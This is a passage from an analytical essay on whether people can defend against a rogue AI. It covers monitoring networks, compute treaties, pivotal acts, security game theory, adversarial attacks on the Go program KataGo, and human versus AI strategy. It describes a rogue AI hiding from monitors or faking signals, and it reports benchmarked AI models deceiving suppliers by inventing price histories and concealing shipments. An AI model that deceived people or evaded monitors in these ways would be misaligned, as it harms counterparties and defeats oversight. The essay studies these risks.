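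The readers were discussing an "AI immune system", the essay's example of a change that many institutions could make together. It would include a far more secure internet and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Monitoring is fairly simple when the target isn't trying to hide, as in a natural epidemic, but a rogue AI could behave normally until it had moved to shielded computers, or send a false signal that a device had fired.

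The network would also meet resistance before it was switched on. Yudkowsky asked what kind of violence its supporters had in mind for countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He added that vague proposals only sound gentler than his own example of burning all GPUs.

### Treaties, chips and deterrence

Governments have limited dangerous technologies without help from AI. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo used nuclear weapons to argue that ways of controlling a technology become visible as people learn how it works. Successful arms control would have been hard to describe before anyone knew the details of uranium enrichment, but governments could plan much better once they knew them. He thought AI was following the same course, since limits on computing power had seemed much less relevant before modern machine learning. He added that a Yudkowsky of the 1930s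 would have called an accurate account of the next 80 years "insanely optimistic".

Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but he thought this was because not every country can mine uranium, centrifuges are hard to build, and a few great powers had no interest in letting the weapons spread. By contrast, he pointed to biological weapons, where countries learned the specifics and wrote treaties that failed.

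Carl Shulman, another participant, replied that the Biological Weapons Convention had no verification provisions because the great powers did not care much about these weapons. They insisted on verification for nuclear and chemical weapons, where it worked. The convention also permitted "defensive" research that Shulman considered about as bad as the offensive kind. He said the equivalent for AI would be for governments to sign a pleasant statement of safety principles and then build dangerous AGI anyway. Yudkowsky found this extremely plausible. On Shulman's account, the convention failed because governments were not serious about it, which leaves open whether they would be serious about AI.

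Opponents would have more reason to cheat with AGI than with a bomb. Yudkowsky said he would worry less if AGI were like a bomb, with a clearly labelled button for destroying the world and no extra wealth for whoever built a stronger one. Ngo pointed out that nuclear power makes money too. Yudkowsky answered that a country can grow richer by building more nuclear plants without approaching an unmarked point where the atmosphere catches fire.

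Yudkowsky later set out his own treaty in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). The treaty would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, with no exception for governments or armies, and track every GPU sold. Its members would be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even at the risk of war. The cap would have to fall over time, because better algorithms do the same job with fewer chips. Ngo had cited an estimate by OpenAI that efficiency improved 44-fold in seven years. At that rate, a training run that once needed 1,000 chips would need only about 23 after seven years, which inspectors would find much harder to detect. The cap would have to fall by about 42% a year to keep the same AI out of reach. Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers could have kept a bomb-like AGI locked up for those seven years if they controlled all the chips, but he feared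 that after a larger change in methods they would have to control individual GPUs.

Deterrence relies on fear of the response. Yudkowsky credited nuclear weapons with getting the great powers to stop fighting the largest wars they could, and noted that nobody has an incentive to start a global nuclear war. A careless AI developer is harder to deter because the developer expects no disaster, and if one happens, there may be nobody left to retaliate. States would have to detect and punish some earlier step, such as assembling the chips.

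### Opponents that the plan creates

Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who proposed the "immune system", thinks developers would provoke some of the opposition themselves. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he criticises the idea that the first company with safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. He argues that the side effects begin with hiring. The company needs people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they will find it hard to work with outsiders and eventually with each other. As some of them leave, rival companies learn of the plan. The rivals fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race to build AGI first and take more risks.

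Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AGI companies planning to do it themselves. He thinks they overlook the alternative of demonstrating surprising new abilities to influential outsiders who can then help regulate AI.

In the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, John Wentworth doubted that governments would stop dangerous AI work. He noted that they had seen frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and had not banned it, even though it offers no great profits and people already know why plagues are bad. He also said Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Wentworth thought a company acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after rivals reacted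 to its plans. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the years of hostile preparation it would require. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work than he had expected, though they still had not banned it.

Another commenter asked what the company would do after melting the GPUs. Every government would regard the company as an enemy, and if it survived, governments would rebuild the chip factories. The company would need an AI that could hold off the world's armies, or it would have to become a government itself. On this view, a forcible pivotal act would start the sort of long contest it was supposed to prevent.

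Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, defended keeping such acts under discussion. In a reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he pointed out that a cautious choice can reduce the harm an actor causes directly but allow more harm overall. When the US drug regulator blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more damage. By analogy, a company that refuses to act against its rivals will not destroy the world itself, but one of them may. How much this should worry the company depends on the deadline argument, because Critch's slower process may not finish in time if careless developers are only months behind.

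Neither side denies that there will be opponents, but Critch argues that their number depends on who acts and how openly. A government that helps design an inspection system has less reason to fight it than one that discovers a private company's plan to destroy its data centres.

### How much resistance each measure meets

The measures differ widely in who would resist them and in what those opponents could do.

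| Measure | Who resists | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine against a natural disease, or a cheap alignment method | Few people | Decline to use it |
| Verified program on a simple device | Attackers | Look for another target |
| Audits, treaties and limits on computing power | Companies and governments that gain by cheating | Hide chips, stay outside the agreement, or make do with fewer chips |
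| Repairing software and searching for rogue AI | Attackers and misaligned AIs | Change methods, hide, or attack the monitors |
| Shutting down other projects by force | Most developers and governments | Race, retaliate and rebuild |

Some protective inventions therefore do not have to be deployed against opponents. But vaccines and verified programs do not stop a developer who ignores every safe method. If one such developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the world also needs inspections, monitoring or force, all of which have opponents. A country that hides chips from inspectors may be fairly predictable, but a rogue AI could study the system built to catch it and adapt its behaviour.

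## When does an opponent make adaptive planning necessary?

An inspection agency may not need to keep changing its methods, even if it expects a rogue AI to study them. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else chooses, includes contests in which a defender can publish a rule and follow it forever, and even the cleverest opponent gains nothing by studying it. The adaptation premise therefore requires both an opponent who adapts and a contest in which the defender has no such rule or cannot find it.

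### A guard, a storm and a thief

Suppose a guard can protect one of two sites each night, one worth 3 and the other worth 1, and loses a site's value whenever harm reaches it unprotected. If the harm comes from storms, weather records are all the guard needs. For example, if one storm arrives each night and hits the valuable site 20% of the time and the other site 80% of the time, guarding the valuable site every night loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average, while guarding the other loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The guard should always protect the less valuable site, because leaving the valuable one unguarded does not make storms more likely to hit it.

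A thief who watches the guard would move to whichever site is unguarded, so always guarding the cheap site loses 3 a night and always guarding the valuable site loses 1. The guard can do better than either by choosing at random. If the guard protects the valuable site with probability *p*, the average loss is 3(1 − *p*) from a raid there and *p* from a raid on the cheap site. Both equal 0.75 when *p* is 0.75, so the guard can draw a card each evening and go to the cheap site only on a heart. Even a thief who knows this rule cannot push the average loss above 0.75 without seeing the card.

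No other rule gives the guard a better guarantee, because a thief who chooses at random, raiding the valuable site a quarter of the time, gains 0.75 on average wherever the guard stands.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in this way. His *minimax theorem* covers any game with two players and a finite number of moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which game theorists call a *zero-sum* game. Let *L(p, q)* be the guard's average loss when the guard chooses among sites with probabilities *p* and the thief with probabilities *q*. Then:

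min over *p* [ max over *q* *L(p, q)* ] = max over *q* [ min over *p* *L(p, q)* ]

On the left, the guard commits to a rule and the thief picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the thief commits first. Since the two sides are equal, the guard loses nothing by revealing the rule.

The card rule is a *fixed strategy*, a rule of action set in advance that nobody revises in response to the opponent. A fixed strategy can include random choices and responses to what the opponent does. "If the alarm rings, go to the gate" is fixed as long as nobody rewrites it, and a complete fixed strategy for chess would list a reply to every position.

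The card rule limits the guard's losses but doesn't always minimize them. Against the storms it would lose 0.75 a night, while standing at the cheap site would lose only 0.6. A guard who noticed that a thief had habits could also lose less than 0.75 by exploiting them. Adapting would help in that case, but this doesn't show that it is necessary, as the premise requires.

### What defeats a fixed strategy

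If a third site, worth 2, is missing from the guard's list, the thief raids it every night and the guard loses 2 each time. Once the guard knows about it, the best rule is to protect the site worth 3 with probability 0.6, the site worth 2 with probability 0.4, and the site worth 1 never. The guard then loses 1.2 on average from a raid on either of the sites worth 3 and 2, and 1 from a raid on the site worth 1, so the average loss is at most 1.2.

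The new rule is as fixed as the old one. The guard had to revise because the model of the game was incomplete, and a guard with a full list would have started with the right rule. Revising once gives nearly all of the benefit. Over 100 nights, a guard who never revises loses 200, while one who revises after the first night loses about 121.

A change in what the sites are worth has a similar effect. If the owner of the original two sites moves some goods and the cheap one becomes worth 6, the card rule loses 4.5 a night, while a new rule would lose only 2. The guard has to revise the rule only if the change was unforeseen, because a move that happens every December could have been written into the original rule.

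The theorem can still apply when opponents hide information. In two-player poker, for example, the players hide their cards, but both know what is in the pack. Problems arise when the defender is wrong about what the opponent can find out. Suppose the thief has bribed someone to reveal the guard's card each evening. The thief then always raids the other site, and the average loss doubles to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. Standing at the valuable site every night would reduce the loss to 1, but the guard has no reason to switch without suspecting the bribe.

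Many real contests are also not zero-sum. The guard can still guarantee a limit on losses, but threats or bargains might achieve much more. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which a player earns 2 if both sides move at once. The player earns 3.5 by first committing to choose between two moves at random with equal probability, because this changes the other side's best reply. Here a fixed strategy is worth more than flexibility, as it often is in deterrence. But the player must know what the other side wants to choose the right commitment, and defenders may not know, for example, whether a terrorist would still benefit from the publicity of being caught.

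### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), proved a result that seems to favour the adaptation premise. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he describes a game played on a table of letters. One player picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross, and the regulator wants the outcome to vary as little as possible.

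Ashby's main example has nine rows and three columns, and no letter appears twice in the same column. The regulator may be able to produce the same letter for three different rows by using a new column each time. On the fourth row the regulator has to reuse a column, which brings in a new letter. Nine possible moves against three possible responses therefore leave at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes. If *V* is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes:

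*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

Ashby shortened his *law of requisite variety* to "only variety can destroy variety". In security, this means that if attackers have nine methods and each needs its own response, a defender with three responses can stop at most three of the methods.

The law allows a defence to be less varied than the attacks. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. One drinks sherry or wine, another gin or brandy, and the third red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has only whisky, gin and sherry, but gin and sherry are enough for all three. A tortoise's shell is a more extreme case, since it protects against many kinds of blow without responding to any. Ashby contrasts it with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch and parry every thrust. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*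 subtracts a further term from the right-hand side for such passive protection, and gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment by increasing or decreasing its random movement.

The verified program from the previous section works like a shell, which blocks many different attacks in the same way, while a team that searches for rogue AIs is closer to a fencer, who has to answer each attack differently. Ashby's law is a theorem about tables of disturbances and responses, so we can't use it to work out how much of security is of each kind. We can only learn that by studying real attacks to see how many share a remedy.

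The law does not require the regulator to plan either. Ashby's regulator specifies one response to each possible move in advance, so a long enough list would be sufficient. Ashby also takes the table of possible moves as given. If a move arises that is not in the table, the regulator is in the same position as the guard with the missing site.

### Fixed strategies at airports and in parks

Since 2007, police and park rangers have used software that solves larger versions of the guard's problem. Researchers call these problems *Stackelberg security games*, in which the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. If the defender covers a target with probability *c*, an attack there gives the defender an average result of:

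*c* × (result if covered) + (1 − *c*) × (result if uncovered)

The attacker's average has the same form with different values. The software searches for the coverage that leaves the defender best off after the attacker has chosen the most attractive target.

The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using the ARMOR system for road checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November. For the dogs, it weighed up to 784 possible assignments against an attack on any of eight terminals. It also allowed for at least four types of adversary, such as smugglers and terrorists. Pita and colleagues give an example with three possible checkpoints, of which A and B matter much more than C. The software might give A and B together a 70% chance and each of the other two pairs a 15% chance, then draw the day's pair at random using those probabilities.

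People made most of the judgements. The researchers and police estimated how much damage each attack would do, and the police chose how many checkpoints to run. Officers with specific intelligence could force or forbid a checkpoint. The software warned them when their choice conflicted with its calculations, because frequent changes would undo the benefit of the random schedule. Officers also disliked an early version that planned the dog patrols in great detail, and preferred a looser schedule that let them respond to events.

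In the researchers' calculations for one Friday, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37, while six teams that chose terminals with equal probability scored −1.47. But these scores come from the same model that produced the schedule, so any terminal missing from the model would also be missing from the scores. The police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment. According to *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the police went on using the system for ten years, and attacks were too rare for anyone to measure how many it prevented.

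Fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro is common enough to measure, and *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes the trial there as the largest field evaluation of a security game up to that time. The first schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, who then had no plan for the rest of the shift. To handle these interruptions, the researchers replaced each schedule with a longer fixed strategy that gave a next step from wherever an officer was. In a 21-day comparison in 2013, officers using the new strategy caught significantly more evaders than the usual patrols did.

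Fixed strategies can even include bluffing. Perrault and colleagues describe a plan for drones that flash a warning light at poachers. The drone always flashes when a ranger is near and sometimes flashes when none is, with a probability low enough that poachers still take the light seriously.

PAWS, a system for planning patrols against poachers, relies more on data. It divides a park into one-kilometre squares, predicts from past patrols where rangers will find snares, and plans routes meant to help them find as many as possible. In a first test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers went to two areas that the model marked as dangerous but that patrols had seldom visited. They found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91% of earlier months. In an eight-month test across 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in the areas marked high-risk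 as in those marked low-risk. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports that rangers detected poaching in 38 squares during a later five-month test in Murchison Falls National Park. These tests show that the predictions were useful, but not that poaching fell, since poachers could have moved their snares elsewhere.

Users of these systems discovered gaps in the underlying models. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) notes that the first version of PAWS ignored terrain and elevation when designing routes, so the researchers had to add them. Early predictions also ignored snares that rangers had walked past without seeing. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) raises the more basic concern that the standard model, in which the attacker observes the defender's probabilities and responds perfectly, may not fit every case. Researchers are still working on this problem, and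 *Beyond Best Response* (2026) studies the use of deception to protect a defender whose model of the attacker is wrong.

Together these deployments are good evidence that a defender does not always have to improvise against an intelligent opponent. They are weaker evidence about defence against AI, which may involve targets that change faster than an airport's terminals and attackers that, unlike poachers, can rehearse against a copy of the defender's software.

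### Superhuman Go programs that lost

Go programs have faced opponents who could rehearse. Go is a zero-sum game with completely known rules, so a perfect fixed strategy exists, but the game is too large for anyone to compute it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had learned an approximation of that strategy by playing against itself and played far better than any person.

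In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go AI KataGo. This attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up KataGo's move in any position. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead, and the training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

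When the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker lost to human amateurs. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method from the attacker's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

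In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from such positions. The old attacker lost all 50 games against one of the retrained networks. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even though the network was now looking much further ahead. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One of the two put KataGo through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. The other replaced the type of neural network that Go programs normally use with a *vision transformer*, a design that processes the board differently. The table gives the win rates of ring-capturing attackers. Each defended version faced an attacker trained against it.

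| Version of the Go program | Positions it examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
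| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the final program beat nearly every earlier attacker, and training the attacker that won 42% of the time took 26% as much computing power as training the program. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the program, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

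The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues thought a full defence might be possible with training on a much wider range of attacks, or with methods designed to approach a minimax strategy. Programs using the latter had already beaten professional poker players.

The results support part of the adaptation premise. A frozen defence with a hidden weakness lost to an opponent that was free to search for it, even though the defender had the complete rules of the game. Keeping the program secret would have given only partial protection. The ring-capturing attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, which it had never trained against.

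But KataGo lost even though it planned adaptively, looking many moves ahead and revising its plan after every move. It still lost when it examined 10 million positions. It could not learn from one game to the next. When Tseng and colleagues allowed it to learn over nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. A defender who sees each new attack early can therefore keep up with a routine of collecting losses and retraining, provided that no single loss is fatal. Losses in Go are not fatal, but a defender against rogue AI may not survive the first one.

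### Revising a plan and planning ahead

The premise requires both revision and planning over a long period, but a defender can need either without the other. The guard who discovered the third site had to revise the plan, but only needed to plan one night at a time.

Now suppose the guard knows about all three sites and can build a wall that makes the site worth 3 permanently safe. Fetching the materials takes ten nights, during which nobody stands guard and the thief takes 3 each night. The guard loses 30 over those nights, compared with 12 under ordinary guarding. Once the wall is up, the guard can divide the nights between the other two sites and hold the average loss to about 0.67, which saves about 0.53 a night. Building the wall therefore reduces the total loss if the raids continue for more than about 44 nights, including the first ten. A guard who considers only tonight will never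 build it, but the whole plan can be settled on the first day and never revised.

Full adaptive planning becomes necessary when investments take a long time to pay off and the game changes in unforeseen ways before they do. Defending software for two years has both features. Rewriting an old program to reduce its flaws may take a year, and in that time attackers may move to a different program or find a method that works just as well on the rewritten version. The defenders then have to decide whether to finish the work, which depends on what they expect the attackers to do next. The airport police faced no such decision, since they could keep the same terminals and the same kind of schedule from year to year.

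Even when plans needed revising, people could do it without a goal-directed AI. Police officers overrode ARMOR, researchers added the terrain to PAWS, and KataGo's developer chose the new training positions. They usually had weeks or months to make these changes.

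## Can people supply the strategy?

The police, rangers and programmers who revised those plans faced smugglers, poachers and a Go program that learned one trick at a time. A more capable AI could look further ahead than these opponents and change its methods faster. The substitution premise holds that neither people nor a collection of bounded services can plan well enough to hold off such an AI, but people would not have to face it unaided.

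### People with short-horizon AI

Three years before Barak criticised the plan for an AI scientist, he and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that people could compete successfully with AI that plans over years. They object to stories in which AI fights people who have no AI of their own, and think the real contest is between long-horizon AI and people who use short-horizon AI. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI.

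They define a goal as short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence before trying it. Short-horizon AI includes systems that act in the world, such as self-driving cars and programs that trade shares, so the category is wider than tool-like AI and close to Drexler's bounded services.

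Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they doubt that, in several key domains, only AI of this kind will be powerful. That hypothesis is very close to the substitution premise.

Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. A weather model that uses enormous computing power easily beats a simple one at forecasting the next few days, but its advantage shrinks for later dates, and eventually it does no better than a rule of thumb. They think companies and countries are much the same, because results depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. A brilliant planner's advantage over a sensible one should therefore shrink the further ahead they plan. They expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

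But a player can win without predicting far ahead. A chess engine cannot predict the board forty moves ahead, yet it beats grandmasters because slightly better moves add up. If one side has a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 separate small contests, it will finish ahead about 89% of the time, even if it never plans beyond the current contest. This supports Barak and Edelman's argument as much as it weakens it, since people with good short-horizon AI can accumulate small wins too. A long-horizon AI would need some further advantage, such as recognizing when to lose one contest on purpose to gain access to a system that matters in the next five.

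One reader of the essay replied that an AI needs to find only one long plan that people cannot match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such plan. Another thought they were wrong about which jobs require long-range planning. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed it, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter. If that reader is right, an AI that takes over science and engineering will need some long-range planning to do that work well.

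### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support their argument with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations, which an earlier study by Dal Bó and colleagues grouped by occupation.

| Occupation | Cognitive score (standard deviations above average) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
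| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The heads of large companies score 0.85 standard deviations above average, which is about the 80th percentile on a bell curve. Doctors, who earn a third as much, score 1.2 above, or about the 88th percentile. Barak and Edelman expect AI's main advantage over people to be fast processing of information, which such tests roughly measure. They argue that if this skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. They doubt that companies are overlooking better candidates, given how much companies pay their leaders.

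This is the weakest part of their case. Leaders would average three standard deviations above the mean only if the test measured nearly everything that matters in the job. If companies chose the most promising person in every thousand, and promise had a correlation of 0.25 with the test score, the people chosen would score about 0.84 standard deviations above average, almost exactly the Swedish figure. Even a correlation of 0.5 would give only 1.7. The scores are therefore what we would expect if intelligence helps an executive, along with experience, stamina and knowing the right people.

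The table also contains some evidence against their conclusion. Among chief executives, both scores and pay rise with the size of the company, which suggests that ability is worth more where the decisions are bigger. All these men are also within the normal human range. An AI that reads every report its organisation produces and runs a thousand copies of itself differs from any chief executive much more than chief executives differ from doctors.

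### Drexler on who keeps the decision

Drexler reached a similar conclusion by asking what leaders would want. In a chapter of his 2019 report, he considers whether competition would force them to hand strategic decisions to AI. He expects them to have to hand over tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance and high-speed trading, because anyone who decides more slowly loses. But strategic decisions are less urgent and have higher stakes, and people often disagree about what would count as success. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options. It does not need to put money, lives and political risk on a single scale, because it can drop any option that is worse than another in every respect and let people choose among the rest.

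Drexler thinks people would lose little speed by choosing the strategy themselves, because a strategy that took years to settle can include very fast responses. American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate and overwhelming counterstrike. Leaders can also change a long-term strategy after adopting it. Unless they are very confident that an AI shares their preferences, each further decision they hand over brings more risk and less benefit. He therefore expects them to keep their authority unless someone removes them by force.

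That argument is persuasive for a leader who is comfortably ahead. A government that is losing a war may accept a risk from its own AI that it would refuse in peacetime, and its enemy, seeing this, may do the same. Drexler answers that defenders could have far more resources for analysis and planning than any attacker, but this assumes that they have prepared well in advance.

### Attackers who change faster than people respond

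The trouble with human control may be the time it takes. Let attackers switch to a new method every *T* hours, and let defenders take *D* hours to respond to each one. A new method works until the response arrives, so the defenders are exposed for this share of the time:

exposed share = *D* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1

If a response takes 24 hours and attackers switch methods every 30 days, their current method goes unanswered for 24 of every 720 hours, or about 3% of the time. If they switch every day, it goes unanswered 100% of the time, because each response arrives just as the attackers abandon the method it was meant to stop.

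Only part of the delay comes from people. Someone or something also has to write, test and install each repair, and AI can speed up that work. Suppose the technical work takes 20 hours, the human decision takes 4, and attackers switch every 240 hours. The defenders are exposed 10% of the time, and removing the people would reduce this only to 8.3%. If AI then makes both the attackers and the technical work ten times faster, attackers switch every 24 hours and the technical work takes 2. Without people, the defenders would still be exposed 8.3% of the time, but with them the share rises to 25%, because the human decision still takes 4 hours.

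Drexler replies that people can approve responses in advance. If rules agreed beforehand cover 90% of the attackers' changes, the average delay falls to 2.4 hours and the exposed share to 10%. But once the attackers learn which methods trigger an automatic response, they will concentrate on the others, and the exposed share will climb back towards 25%.

Drexler thinks events that demand a large, unforeseen and superhumanly fast change of strategy will be rare, especially if leaders have had excellent advice. If one happened, a leader could quickly choose from a list of good options. He adds that people could approve strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. This would solve the problem of speed, but an AI ordered to do whatever is necessary when its rules don't cover a situation would be choosing the strategy itself in the cases where strategy matters most.

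The formula also treats all changes of method alike. Most are tactical, such as moving an attack to a different server, and a program can handle them using rules set in advance. Deciding whether hospitals or power stations should get scarce engineers first is strategic, and the right answer rarely changes overnight. People can therefore supply the strategy even against fast attacks, as long as strategic decisions come up slowly. How often this is true depends on which steps in a real cyber operation have to wait for a person.

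### Plans that people cannot check

More time would not help if people could not understand the plan. A chess program may give up its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply, all the way to a win. If the opponent has six more moves and 30 choices each time, the complete justification ends in 30⁶, or 729 million, positions, even though the program needs only one answer to each reply. Another program could check them all, but a person could not, so a human player who copies the move is trusting the machine.

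Barak and Edelman call the business version of this arrangement an "AI CEO". The AI picks a strategy that has no short explanation and works only if the company sticks with it. They contrast it with an "AI advisor", which explains each decision by its effect on something people can understand. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. If defence against rogue AI requires strategies like the AI CEO's, the AI will be setting the strategy even if people approve its orders. Drexler's list of options would not help much, because people cannot compare plans they do not understand.

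Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans are worth having. A tree of moves and countermoves is reliable in chess, where the rules fix what can happen next. Outside a game, a ten-step plan will unfold as expected only about 35% of the time if the planner has a 90% chance of being right about each step. They also point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took people thousands of years to discover. An AI might likewise need only an hour to explain a strategy that no person would have thought of.

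The comparison with quantum mechanics offers limited reassurance. Students can accept the theory because physicists have repeated the experiments many times, but a plan against a rogue AI may get only one trial. Some good plans may also have no explanation much shorter than the whole tree of possible moves and replies.

People could try an unexplained plan in stages and stop if the results disappoint. This works for plans that improve matters steadily, but not for plans that make things worse first. In chess, a player who sacrifices the queen and then abandons the plan is worse off than one who never tried it. Drexler suggests using other AI systems to examine a plan's effects. People would then rely on those systems' judgement as well as the planner's, which helps unless both miss the same problems.

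Defenders can refuse any plan they don't understand, but they then give up whatever advantage the best plan has over the best one they do understand. A chess player who did this against a strong engine would lose nearly every game. Barak and Edelman expect the advantage to be small in contests less predictable than chess, and this accounts for much of their disagreement with people who fear an AI strategist.

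### Whether people add anything

Chess is also the standard example of people becoming unnecessary. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone in "advanced chess" tournaments. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament of this kind seems to have been held since AlphaZero appeared and programs became much stronger, presumably because the person would have nothing to contribute.

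Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If results are normally distributed, the combination would do better in about 44% of comparisons. It tended to do worse on tasks that involved making decisions, and did better on those that involved creating something. Adding AI improved results when people alone outperformed the AI, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better.

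These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI in them is now old, and a typical laboratory task is much shorter than a two-year defence. They also measure performance, which is only one reason to keep people involved. Unlike chess players, people defending a country's computers have to decide what counts as winning, including how much surveillance the public will accept, and no program can settle that by calculating further. A human veto is also a precaution against a misaligned AI, so it may be worth having even if it makes the average decision slightly worse, as long as the difference isn't enough to lose the contest.

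If the same pattern holds for strategy, a human strategist with AI advisers should beat an AI alone for as long as people are the better strategists.

### AI in business

Running a business takes some of the abilities that a long defence needs, such as planning ahead, dealing with other people and responding to competitors. Andon Labs designed *Vending-Bench 2* to test whether models stay coherent while running a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and scores them on their final bank balance. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of about $15,500.

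In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported on three newer models, each starting with $500. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, which was less than the older Opus 5 had made. The three then competed in four games, with machines at the same location. Sol won three, but its average balance was $10,530, 27% lower than when it had no rivals. All three models deceived their suppliers. Opus made up price histories, Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. So the models can now keep a simple business growing for a simulated year, though an owner might object to their methods.

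AI models have done much worse with real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each invented and ran five businesses (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website, email and the ability to create further agents. No person could help, and the rules banned cold outreach to customers. The businesses opened on 30 November, and 77 hours later all 15 had lost money.

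| Model | Total sales, five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending the least. Its businesses sold nothing, and it put only about $65 into advertising for each. This is poor evidence about long-term strategy, because few human founders would make a profit in their first three days either, and the test had no human competitors. The test does show that doing well in a simulation does not guarantee finding customers. An earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, had a similar result. An agent with an existing phone app and $350 spent 24 hours trying to grow the business. It made several good changes to the code but kept searching for a way to reach customers, and gained five users and no new revenue.

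Neither trial included anyone who was trying to make the AI fail. Wall Street Journal reporters did try, with an AI that ran a vending machine using Andon Labs' hardware and software. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. Barak and Edelman had doubted that superior intelligence makes anyone much better at manipulating people, since a clever adult still struggles to get a toy away from a child. In this case people manipulated the AI, and a strategist with that weakness would be a liability against attackers.

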